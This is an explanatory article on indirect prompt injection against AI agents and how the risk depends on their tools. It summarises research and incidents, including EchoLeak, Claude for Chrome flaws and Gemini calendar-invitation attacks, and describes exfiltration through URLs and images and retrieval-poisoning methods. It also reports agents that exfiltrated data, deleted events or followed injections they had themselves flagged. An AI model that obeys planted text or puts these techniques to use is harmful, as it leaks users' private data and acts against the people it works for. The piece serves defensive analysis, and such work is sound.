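# How the prompt injection risk of AI agents depends on their tools

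## How text returned by a tool can take over an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. The tools let it browse the web, read and send email, run code, query a database or call a company's internal services. Each tool result, whether text or an image, enters the model's context, the material from which the model produces its next step. Much of that material comes from strangers. Anyone who can write a web page, an email or a product review can put an instruction in it, and an agent that reads the instruction while working for someone else may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

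Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives an everyday example in which a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's inquiry but also contains white text, invisible to the user, with instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the agent follows them, the user still gets the drafts, and the email software has worked normally throughout.

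An online shop, for example, might use an agent for customer support. The shop may give it an inbox, a browser for checking parcel tracking pages, an order database, a script runner for calculations, and a refund API (an interface through which software can pay a customer back). It may also give the agent only two of these. How much harm a sentence planted in text the agent reads can do to the shop depends heavily on which tools the agent has.

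### The agent loop

The model itself never runs a tool. It produces a request, and other software, the harness, carries the request out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* breaks the exchange into five steps, which in the shop would go like this:

1. The harness sends the model a task, such as answering the new mail, along with a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it asks for the unread messages.
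3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness sends the model a new request, which contains the original task, the model's own reply and the tool result.
5. If the model asks for another tool, the loop goes back to the second step. Otherwise it ends.

The problem arises at the fourth step. Each round adds to the context, so after a few rounds the model is choosing its next call based on the shop's rules, an employee's request and perhaps a dozen emails from people the shop doesn't know. An instruction that arrived in the second round is normally still in the context in the ninth. Anthropic's format even puts the tool result inside a message with the user's role, though in a separate block.

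For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers. The model can then run several searches before the shop's software receives anything, so the shop cannot filter a result before the model acts on it.

### Why orders and data run together

A model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers divide the sequence with tags that mark whether each stretch comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a fixed format of this kind. Some roles are supposed to have more authority than others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that assigns an authority level to each instruction. The company's first Model Spec, from 2024, required models to treat any instruction inside a tool output as information, and thezvi quotes that passage with approval in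 *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. But the model has to learn and apply this rule, because no separate mechanism enforces it.

Developers have largely solved a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, in which a careless website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes any commands the visitor typed. A parameterised query prevents this by fixing the command's structure first and supplying the visitor's text separately, so that the database cannot parse that text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token and does not handle commands and data differently, as a database does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt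 Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to language itself, which has no grammar that reserves a place for data, and to training that teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers can still put delimiters around a document or add a warning, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

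*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how models represent role tags internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. The researchers then put text in the style of real user messages inside tool tags. Across four models, the text's style outweighed its tag, and the classifier gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool text.

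The same confusion predicted how often an agent obeyed a planted command. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages containing the same command, to upload a secret file, under 212 framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time where it registered most. So a model has no single compliance rate that one could rely on.

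Training does give some protection. In another test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one. They attribute this to models memorising attack patterns, which would explain why unfamiliar attacks still succeed. That seems plausible, though their classifiers cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent roles differently.

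Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a stronger claim: within such an architecture, perfect prevention is impossible. One part of their argument is easy to state. Suppose an observer sees a single internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can achieve is

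½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). With a TV of 0.98, the best possible method still errs once in a hundred guesses. At the input the overlap is certain, because a common word gets the same vector whoever wrote it. In the deeper layers, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. That leaves open how small the error could become in practice. Their theorem also exempts systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead, and this exemption probably matters more to a shop than the theorem does.

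### Direct injection, indirect injection and ordinary bugs

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly referred to direct attacks, which the user types. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of indirect attacks. It distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text on a page for a search to retrieve, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text, for instance by email. An attack could target a specific person or anyone who encountered it.

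Greshake and colleagues tested prompt injection in a chat application they built on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, reading the open web page, fetching URLs, email, an address book and a simple memory. In one demonstration, an email got the model to read the address book and forward the malicious text to the contacts, as a computer worm would. In another, the model saved part of the attack to its memory. After the researchers reset the session, the model behaved normally until a request to recall the last conversation brought the attack back. All the tools in this application returned prepared content, so the demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but not how often they occur. The researchers also steered Bing Chat, a real product, with text in the hidden comments of a web page.

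Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on whom the agent is working for. A customer who uses a shop's chat window to talk the agent into an undeserved refund is attacking directly. If he puts the same words in an email, and the agent reads it while clearing the inbox for an employee, the injection is indirect, and the agent acts with the employee's permissions. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone with few privileges tricks into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that a designer can limit the damage but should not count on removing the confusion.

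Injection also differs from an ordinary flaw in a tool. A rough test is to imagine replacing the model with a fixed program that makes only the calls its programmer wrote. If a malformed order number still crashes the database, the database has a bug that a patch will fix. If the attack needs a model that reads a sentence and acts on it, it is an injection.

Real cases often involve both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes one from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys on the developer's machine and send them out with ping, a basic network command. The harness required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but mistakenly let ping run without it. Correcting that mistake removes one way to send data out, but the agent could still follow instructions hidden in a code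 file.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from traditional security engineering. An attacker needs a source, meaning a channel that carries an outsider's text to the model, and a sink, meaning an action a hijacked agent can take that serves the attacker. In the Claude Code case, the code file was the source and the network command was the sink. A lecture at UT Austin lists pull requests and software dependencies as sources alongside emails and web pages, and shells, files and cloud services as sinks.

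Many tools can both bring in text from strangers and send data out. The shop's browser is a source because it returns pages that strangers wrote. But to fetch a page, it must send a request, and whoever runs the website can read the address in that request. If the agent puts a customer's phone number in the address, it gives the number to whoever runs the site. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues pointed out that search queries and URL fetching can leak data this way. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration, and an agent can do it with a tool meant only for reading.

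### Four questions to ask of any tool

Because the labels overlap, it helps to put the same questions to each tool:

1. Who can write what it returns? For the inbox, anyone who has the address. For the order database the answer is less obvious, since customers may have typed some of the fields.
2. In what form does that text reach the model? A delivery date in a fixed format leaves little room for an order. A web page can hold paragraphs, hidden comments and images, some of which no human reader will see.
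3. What can the call itself do? The refund API pays out money. A script runner can do whatever its files, network access and credentials permit.
4. Which limits suit it? A cap on the amount works for refunds and means nothing for a browser.

David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, a shop's agent could then do only what the stranger can do, such as ask for a refund but not grant one. The rule is attractive, but it would also stop the agent from doing a good part of the job the shop wanted it for. OpenAI uses a similar example, a support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards, and accepts that some customers will deceive the worker. It proposes a deterministic system around the worker that limits how much any one customer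 can get.

Other limits come from older computer security. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and credentials running code can reach. Neither controls what happens to information once the agent legitimately has it, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds information flow control, which tracks data and blocks it from going to forbidden destinations. For example, the shop's agent could be allowed to use a customer's address to answer a delivery question but not to fill in a form on an unknown website. This is hard to enforce because a model mixes all its inputs, and its output doesn't record which input a phrase came from.

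Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, said in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the agent already had approval to run the commands it needed.

### A rough formula for the risk

The answers to these questions feed into a simple estimate:

expected loss = items read × share carrying an aimed injection × chance the agent obeys × loss from the action reached

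An injection is "aimed" if the planted text contains an instruction that this particular agent could carry out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent reads 20,000 emails a month, that one in 10,000 carries an aimed injection, and that the agent obeys 1% of those. If the worst it can do is pay a refund capped at £100, the expected loss is £2 a month. If it can also send out the customer list, and such a leak would cost £500,000, the expected loss rises to £10,000 a month, even though the agent still obeys only 1% of aimed injections.

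The formula is useful for seeing which factor a limit changes, but its product is only a rough estimate. It treats each item read as a separate event, although a short injection can direct the agent to a longer one elsewhere, and an instruction saved to memory can affect the agent again weeks later.

The share of texts carrying an injection depends partly on what attackers can gain, because they choose their targets. If a shop's agent can pay refunds, for example, attackers have a reason to send it injections. The second factor therefore tends to rise with the fourth, and multiplying the factors as fixed numbers leaves this out.

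How likely an agent is to obey injected text depends on the attack and the user's request. OpenAI reports an email attack on ChatGPT that worked in 50% of tests when the user had asked for thorough research on a related subject across the day's emails. Anthropic described a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, one that revises its attempts after seeing how the agent responds, as still a "meaningful risk". Even a low rate matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. At 1% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

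Rare disasters can be missed in an average loss, and the action an attacker triggers may be only the first of several. David C advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. The shop can calculate that worst case from its own refund cap if the agent has only the refund API, but if the agent has a script runner, the shop would first have to find out what the scripts can access.

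## Web browsing and pages that anyone can publish

The online shop gives its agent a browser to track parcels. A courier's tracking page is fairly low-risk, but the same browser can open any address. One delivery question can lead the agent from the courier's site to a search engine, and from there to a forum where customers complain about the courier or to a page that somebody published last week.

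Almost anyone can write the content that a web browsing tool returns. Publishing a page is cheap and needs nobody's permission. Attackers don't need their own site, because they can put text in reviews, comments and shared documents on reputable ones. Attacks can also arrive through advertisements and the scripts that a page loads as it opens, according to Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

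### How common planted instructions are

Threat researchers at Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns. Many matches were research papers, teaching material and security articles that quote prompt injections as examples. SecurityWeek reports that Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to filter these out. The remaining matches were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine tricks, helpful guidance for AI readers and some real attacks.

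Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's description of pages containing commands to delete every file on the user's machine. Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. It attributed most of what it found to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan left out social media and searched only for known patterns, so the real amount is probably higher.

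Other observers report similar findings, but with more commercial motives. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected shared tooling. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reported its first case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates that report to 3 March 2026 and counts 22 distinct techniques in it.

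Planted instructions also often stay online for months or longer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) compared 9,676 pages that contained injections in October 2025 with older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the archived pages, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 65% a year earlier. Job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had elevated rates even among popular sites. I think the persistence is more worrying, because an injection that had no effect on agents that only wrote summaries may still be there when an agent with a payment tool reads the page.

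*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than these scans to showing what agents actually encounter, because it starts from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers work at Perplexity, which sells a browser agent, and at Purdue and Rutgers universities. They combined about 603,000 of these pages that a classifier had flagged with a sample of others that matched certain textual cues, which left roughly 1.09 million pages after they removed duplicates. Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and 58,036 pages got at least four of the six votes.

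That is 5.3% of pages that already looked suspicious, so it can't serve as a rate for the whole web. It does show how often a live classifier gives false alarms. Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, roughly nine in ten of its flags would have failed the vote.

Chen and colleagues turned the confirmed pages into a benchmark. They replaced personal details and brand names, kept each injection word for word, and made a copy of every attacked page without the injection. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 carry injections from production websites and 6,488 come from an older benchmark, BrowseSafe. About 43% of the injections are meant to trigger an unauthorised action, 34% to disrupt the task and 18% to exfiltrate data. Most are blunt, and in nearly a quarter of the pairs the injection is in a different language from the page.

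### What the model sees of a page

A person looks at a rendered page. An agent may get one of four quite different things, depending on its harness:

- HTML is the page's source code, including comments, hidden elements and attributes that a browser never displays.
- Markdown is a stripped-down text version with headings and links, which costs far fewer tokens.
- The accessibility tree is the outline of buttons, fields and labels that browsers prepare for screen readers.
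- A screenshot is a picture of the page.

How an agent reads a page determines where an attacker can place instructions. White text on a white background is in the HTML and usually survives conversion to Markdown, but it is invisible in a screenshot. Words inside a photograph are visible to an agent that works from screenshots, but normally not to one that reads the page's text. A label written for blind users appears in the accessibility tree even if sighted visitors never see it.

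BrowseSafe++ provides every page in all four views. Chen and colleagues kept a pair of injected and clean pages only if the injection appeared in every view and the clean page passed as harmless in every view. When a pair failed, they moved the injection elsewhere on the page and tried again, up to three times. This step reduced the number of production pages from 48,092 to 33,561. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model recognises the same words in different surroundings, but not how often a conversion strips an injection out.

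A detector that works well on one view of a web page often does worse on another. In Markdown, the share of attacks that models detected dropped by about 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that assigned the model a new role, offered it a tool or overrode the user's preferences, but by only 4 points for those that openly told it to ignore its instructions. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single view and 88% when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. Some models did much worse on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number out of 100, fell from 78 on its best text view to 38, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost only about 5 points. Tests on HTML are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will perform for an agent that works from screenshots.

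### Search tools, page fetchers and logged-in browsers

"Web access" can mean any of three tools, which give an attacker very different ways to cause harm. A plain search tool sends a query to a search company and gets back titles and short extracts. An attacker can plant text in an extract but normally can't read the query, so they can mostly only cause a wrong answer. A page fetcher requests whatever address the model supplies. A browser agent clicks, types and submits forms, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to their accounts.

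In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how well a page fetcher can be used to leak private data. Their agent had two tools, one that queried a company's internal knowledge base and one that retrieved text from websites. The paper calls the second tool a web search tool, but it opened any address the model gave it, so it was a page fetcher. The knowledge base held a secret about a fictional project. The user asked the agent to summarize a blog post, which consisted of a Wikipedia extract and hidden white text.

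The hidden text instructed the agent to look up the secret, put it in a web address on the attacker's server and request that address. The server logged every request, including the secret in the address. For the company, this is an ordinary page request that changes nothing, so a rule that restricts only write access may well allow it.

Rall and colleagues combined 89 attack templates with 12 variations each and ran all 1,068 texts once against each of 28 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0% to 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4, and the second highest was 29.1%. Fifteen models stayed below 2%, and six of those, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, stayed at zero. Model size made no clear difference. Disguises such as encoding the text or replacing words with emoji mostly lowered the success rate, because the models failed to interpret the disguised instruction.

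The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them. A zero also covers only fixed texts, each tried once. Still, the set-up had no defence outside the model, so the results show how much a company depends on its choice of model if it gives an agent private data and a fetcher without adding any other defence.

A harness can limit what leaks through web addresses without relying on the model. It could refuse addresses that the model composed and open only those that the user typed or a search returned. This would block the simple version of the attack, in which the address contains the secret. An attacker could still publish many links and learn something from which ones the agent opens, but each request would leak far less. The restriction would also break some legitimate work, such as filling an order number into a courier's tracking address.

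An attacker can do much more through an agent whose browser is logged in to the user's accounts. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension "Claude" Poses Security Risks* (2026) relays a warning from the security company Zenity Labs about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension stays logged in, so Claude keeps access to services such as Google Drive and Slack under the user's identity.

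Researchers at LayerX, another security company, showed how attackers could use that access through a flaw they named ClaudeBleed, which let other browser extensions send commands to Claude. Shrivastava lists their demonstrations in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*. The researchers got Claude to share Drive files with outsiders, send email through Gmail, copy code from private repositories, and summarise an inbox and then delete the traces. They also altered buttons and hid warnings on web pages so that a risky step looked safe to the model. A page's owner could do this without a rogue extension, since the owner controls what the page displays.

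Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the firm Manifold Security had found a gap in this fix. The extension starts a task when someone clicks a certain element on claude.ai, but it doesn't check whether a person or a script made the click. Any other extension that can run a script on claude.ai can therefore forge the click. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar, and TechRadar notes that another modifies sales leads in Salesforce.

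By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. With "Act without asking" switched on, the task runs silently, and the rating rises to 9.6. Manifold reported the flaw in May, but Anthropic closed the report because an earlier one already covered the underlying problem. The Hacker News unpacked the 7 July version and found the check still missing, and there was no patch by 14 July.

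Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, but I think it is an ordinary bug in the extension. Nobody has planted any text, and a forged click would work just as well if a fixed program replaced the model. Still, a page that hijacked the same agent through text could reach the same mail, documents and calendar, and would face the same approval box, if there was one. An attack isn't necessarily confined to the browser, either. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman showed that an extension could use Dispatch, another Claude feature, to run code on the user's computer.

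### How often browser agents obey

Chen and colleagues also attacked seven agents on the same 1,024 tasks from their benchmark. Every task ran in a sandbox with web pages, tools, files, messages and invented private data. The researchers defined success before each test, and a program checked the agent's answer, the state of the sandbox or both.

The first attempt used the injection as originally written. If that failed, one model analyzed what the agent had done and why, and another rewrote the injection's wording, formatting or position. The sandbox was reset before each new attempt, and there could be up to 64 attempts in all. An attack counted as successful if any attempt reached the goal, so the adapted rates below are per task, not per attempt.

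| Model behind the agent | Original injection, one attempt | Adapted, goal alters the answer | Adapted, goal changes application state | Adapted, all goals, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
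| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

The original injections are roughly what an agent faces on today's web, while the adapted ones represent an attacker who puts in more effort. How well a model resists the original injections hardly predicts how well it resists the adapted ones. Kimi K2 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 did, but the adapted ones succeeded against it on nearly every task.

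Part of the increase comes from having 64 attempts. If each attempt independently had GPT-5.5's original success rate of 0.49%, attacks would succeed on about 27% of tasks. The actual figure was 65%, so rewriting clearly helped against GPT-5.5. The same calculation for Sonnet 5 gives 73%, but the actual figure was only 31%. Apparently, every revision failed on many tasks against that model, and a few tasks were easy to attack from the start.

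The attacker in this experiment also had much more information than someone who posts a page and waits, because the rewriting drew on a record of the agent's whole run. However, anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent and practice attacks on it. Attacks succeeded against all seven agents in 284 of the 1,024 tasks, so what an attacker learns on one model may help against another. The table doesn't cover the newest flagship models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the study included only in other tests.

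The difference between the two kinds of attacker goal matters most for choosing tools. An attacker who wants to alter the answer might try to get the agent to give the user a false claim or a bad link. To change application state, the agent has to take an action, such as sending a message or editing a file. Attacks aimed at the answer succeeded against Sonnet 5 five times as often as attacks aimed at application state, and against GPT-5.5 almost three times as often. The gap was small for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1.

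One possible reason is that an unrequested action stands out from the task more than a slanted sentence does, and that recent training has concentrated on actions, but the study doesn't test this. A shop can't assume that an agent that resists most attempts to make it send something is equally reliable in what it reports.

Recognising an injection also does not protect a model from following it. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify pages containing injections and, separately, to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 15.83% for Opus 5.5, 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

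The pooled 74% includes models such as Haiku 4.5, whose flags mean little because it also flagged about two thirds of the clean pages. The judge counted any movement towards the planted instruction as following it, even a change of tone or format, while the adaptive test required the attacker's whole goal. That probably explains how Sonnet 5 can follow a fifth of injections in one test and fall to 2% of the original injections in the other. The ranking also reverses between the tests, since GPT-5.5 looks ten times safer than Sonnet 5 by the judge's looser measure but fell to the adaptive attacker twice as often.

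### Classifiers, allowlists and logged-out browsing

A page classifier reads each page before the agent does and blocks suspicious ones. Attacked and clean pages can be hard to tell apart because ordinary pages are also full of instructions, such as "click here to continue". When used as a classifier on HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 96% of attacked pages but also flagged 14% of clean ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 21% of clean pages, and Sonnet 5 flagged 25%. Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacked ones.

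Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on their page pairs. It caught about 98% of attacks on HTML pages with a false-positive rate of 1.35%, and it cost $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. The false-positive rate rose to 7.4% on Markdown. The detector had an advantage because its training and test pages came from the same collection, so it may do worse on other pages.

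Even a 1.35% false positive rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 10,000 carries an injection. For each page with an injection, the detector would block about 135 clean pages on HTML and about 740 on Markdown. A stricter setting lowered the Markdown rate to 0.88%, but the detector then missed more attacks.

The researchers then put the detector in front of the agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated the adaptive attack. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. The attacker succeeded on 60% of tasks after eight attempts, compared with 79% without the detector, and on 84% after 64 attempts, compared with 94%. So the detector stops nearly all of the injections now on the web and delays a determined attacker. However, it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed on clean pages from 98% to 91%.

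Attacks that get past the detector are hard for users to notice, because the agent usually still completes the user's task. It did so in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed application state despite the detector.

When Anthropic's classifiers detect an attack, they adjust Claude's behaviour instead of blocking, so a false alarm should do less harm. How much this helps depends on whether a model behaves differently once warned. It may not, since some models have followed injections they could recognise.

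An allowlist restricts the agent to sites that the operator has chosen. If the harness enforces it on every request, the allowlist limits both who can write to the agent and where the agent can send data. It suits the shop's parcel tracking well, because there are only a few couriers and their pages contain little text from strangers.

It suits general research badly. Once the list includes a forum, a document-sharing service or a code host, strangers can write to the agent again. In BrowseSafe++ about 61% of the injections sit in user comments and posts, shared documents, messages or code-hosting pages, where somebody other than the site's owner usually does the writing. (The researchers moved some injections, so the share is approximate.)

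A list of trusted sites also exposes the agent to any weakness in those sites. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* describes an earlier flaw in which Claude for Chrome trusted every subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain had a bug that let outsiders run their own code there, and a user only had to visit a malicious page for the attack to work. Anthropic has patched the flaw.

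An agent that browses logged out uses a separate browser profile with no saved sessions, so if it is hijacked, it has no mailbox to read or documents to share. In *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Arntz recommends the milder step of limiting which services the assistant can access. Logging out doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent give false answers, which was the easier goal against all seven agents. It also doesn't protect data already in the agent's context, such as a customer's address from the order database, because the agent can still send that data out in a page request.

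The shop loses almost nothing by logging the agent out for parcel tracking. An employee who wants it to reply to marketplace messages under the shop's name has to keep it logged in, and browser agents are sold for this kind of work. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated his expectation that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". Given the results for Sonnet 5, that looks a little too strong for actions, at least when a person approves the important ones. I see little in the evidence so far to contradict him about an extension that acts without asking in a browser logged in to everything.

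## Email and documents that outsiders can send in

Email lets an attacker choose which agent to target, while an attacker who plants text on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit it. Anyone who knows the address of the shop's support inbox can send text to its agent immediately, and can tailor that text to the shop's refund policy. The inbox also contains other customers' messages and the staff's replies, so an agent that obeys the attacker's message has access to private material.

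An attacker needs very little to begin. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants and assumes that the attacker has a laptop and knows the victim's email address. Reaching a second victim took one more email or invitation.

### How a message reaches the model

A planted email can't affect the model until the harness puts it into the model's context. If the user asks for the latest mail, the attacker only needs to have sent the email recently. The shop's support agent is exposed all day because its job is to read everything that comes in.

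An office assistant more often has to search. For example, when an employee asks what a supplier said about delivery times, the harness looks for messages on that subject. Many assistants search by meaning, using an embedding model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers. The harness converts the question the same way and gives the model the few passages whose numbers are most similar. If it selects five, a planted passage has to score higher than the fifth-best genuine one to reach the model.

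In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to get a malicious text retrieved. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public document collections, added one malicious text per question and checked whether it reached the top five results. It never did without extra preparation. They then put about ten extra tokens in front of the text, which a program had chosen by scoring thousands of candidates on the embedding model and refining the best. In most collections, the text now reached the top five almost every time. Finding the tokens cost about 21 cents per question on OpenAI's embedding model. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack failed more often when many genuine documents closely matched the question.

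The failure of the unprepared text is only limited reassurance, because that text had nothing to do with the questions. Chang and colleagues also ran tests on the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. Copying the user's question into the malicious email brought it into the top five results every time for three of four attack goals, and about 60% of the time for the fourth. An attacker can't normally see the question, but a supplier can guess what its customers ask about.

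The more elaborate method also requires the attacker to make a good guess at the embedding model. Tokens chosen for a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's embedding model. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search, and products that also match keywords or re-rank the results may be harder to attack.

Once the email was in the model's context, the attack's success depended on the instructions in the email. In the strongest version of the attack, GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98% of runs, but ran a script that stole login keys in only 2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, the gap suggests that a model trained to refuse suspicious code may carry out a harmful task that looks like office work.

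### Attachments, shared files, invitations and chat

Attachments usually hold much more text than the email around them, and the software that extracts this text may also pass on hidden text. A file in a shared collection can also affect people who have never dealt with its author. If the shop feeds support tickets into a knowledge base for its staff, one planted ticket can reach every employee whose question retrieves it, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out.

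Nassi and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant instructions for Gemini using only the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about the week's events, the calendar tool returned the planted instruction along with the real appointments. In one demonstration Gemini deleted another event. In others it opened the windows of the user's home or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. Some titles contained instructions to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thank you". This delay bypassed a Google rule meant to keep one specialised agent from starting another. The researchers attacked only their own accounts. Before they published, Google added more user confirmations, stricter handling of links and classifiers for injected text.

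Outsiders can't post in a company's chat as easily as they can email the company, because a workspace normally admits only members. But companies invite contractors into channels, and some use software that posts customer enquiries there. An agent that searches such a channel reads those enquiries along with employees' messages.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers questions by searching a user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can talk to it, but *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) showed how an outsider could extract data from it with a single email. Ravia's team at the security company Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

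The email could come from any address. It got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier because its instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. To make Copilot more likely to retrieve the email, the team made it very long and expected the search index to split it into pieces. Each piece had a heading on a different office subject, such as onboarding or leave, with the same instructions underneath. If an employee asked Copilot about any of these subjects, Copilot could retrieve a piece of the email into its context.

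The attacker instructed Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address. That context could include the conversation so far and any files or messages Copilot had fetched. This is less than the whole mailbox, but the attacker didn't have to know what the context contained, because Copilot selected the information.

Copilot could leak the secret without a tool for sending mail. It included an image in its answer, with the secret in the image's address, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically. Microsoft had two protections against such leaks. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but not those written in a less common format. The web page also loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address on request, so it passed the secret to the attacker's server.

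*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, calls it a complete failure of the system's isolation mechanisms. That fits the outcome, but the link filter and the Teams service had ordinary web bugs that a patch can fix. Willison (2025) attributed the leak to one system combining private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, but the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email.

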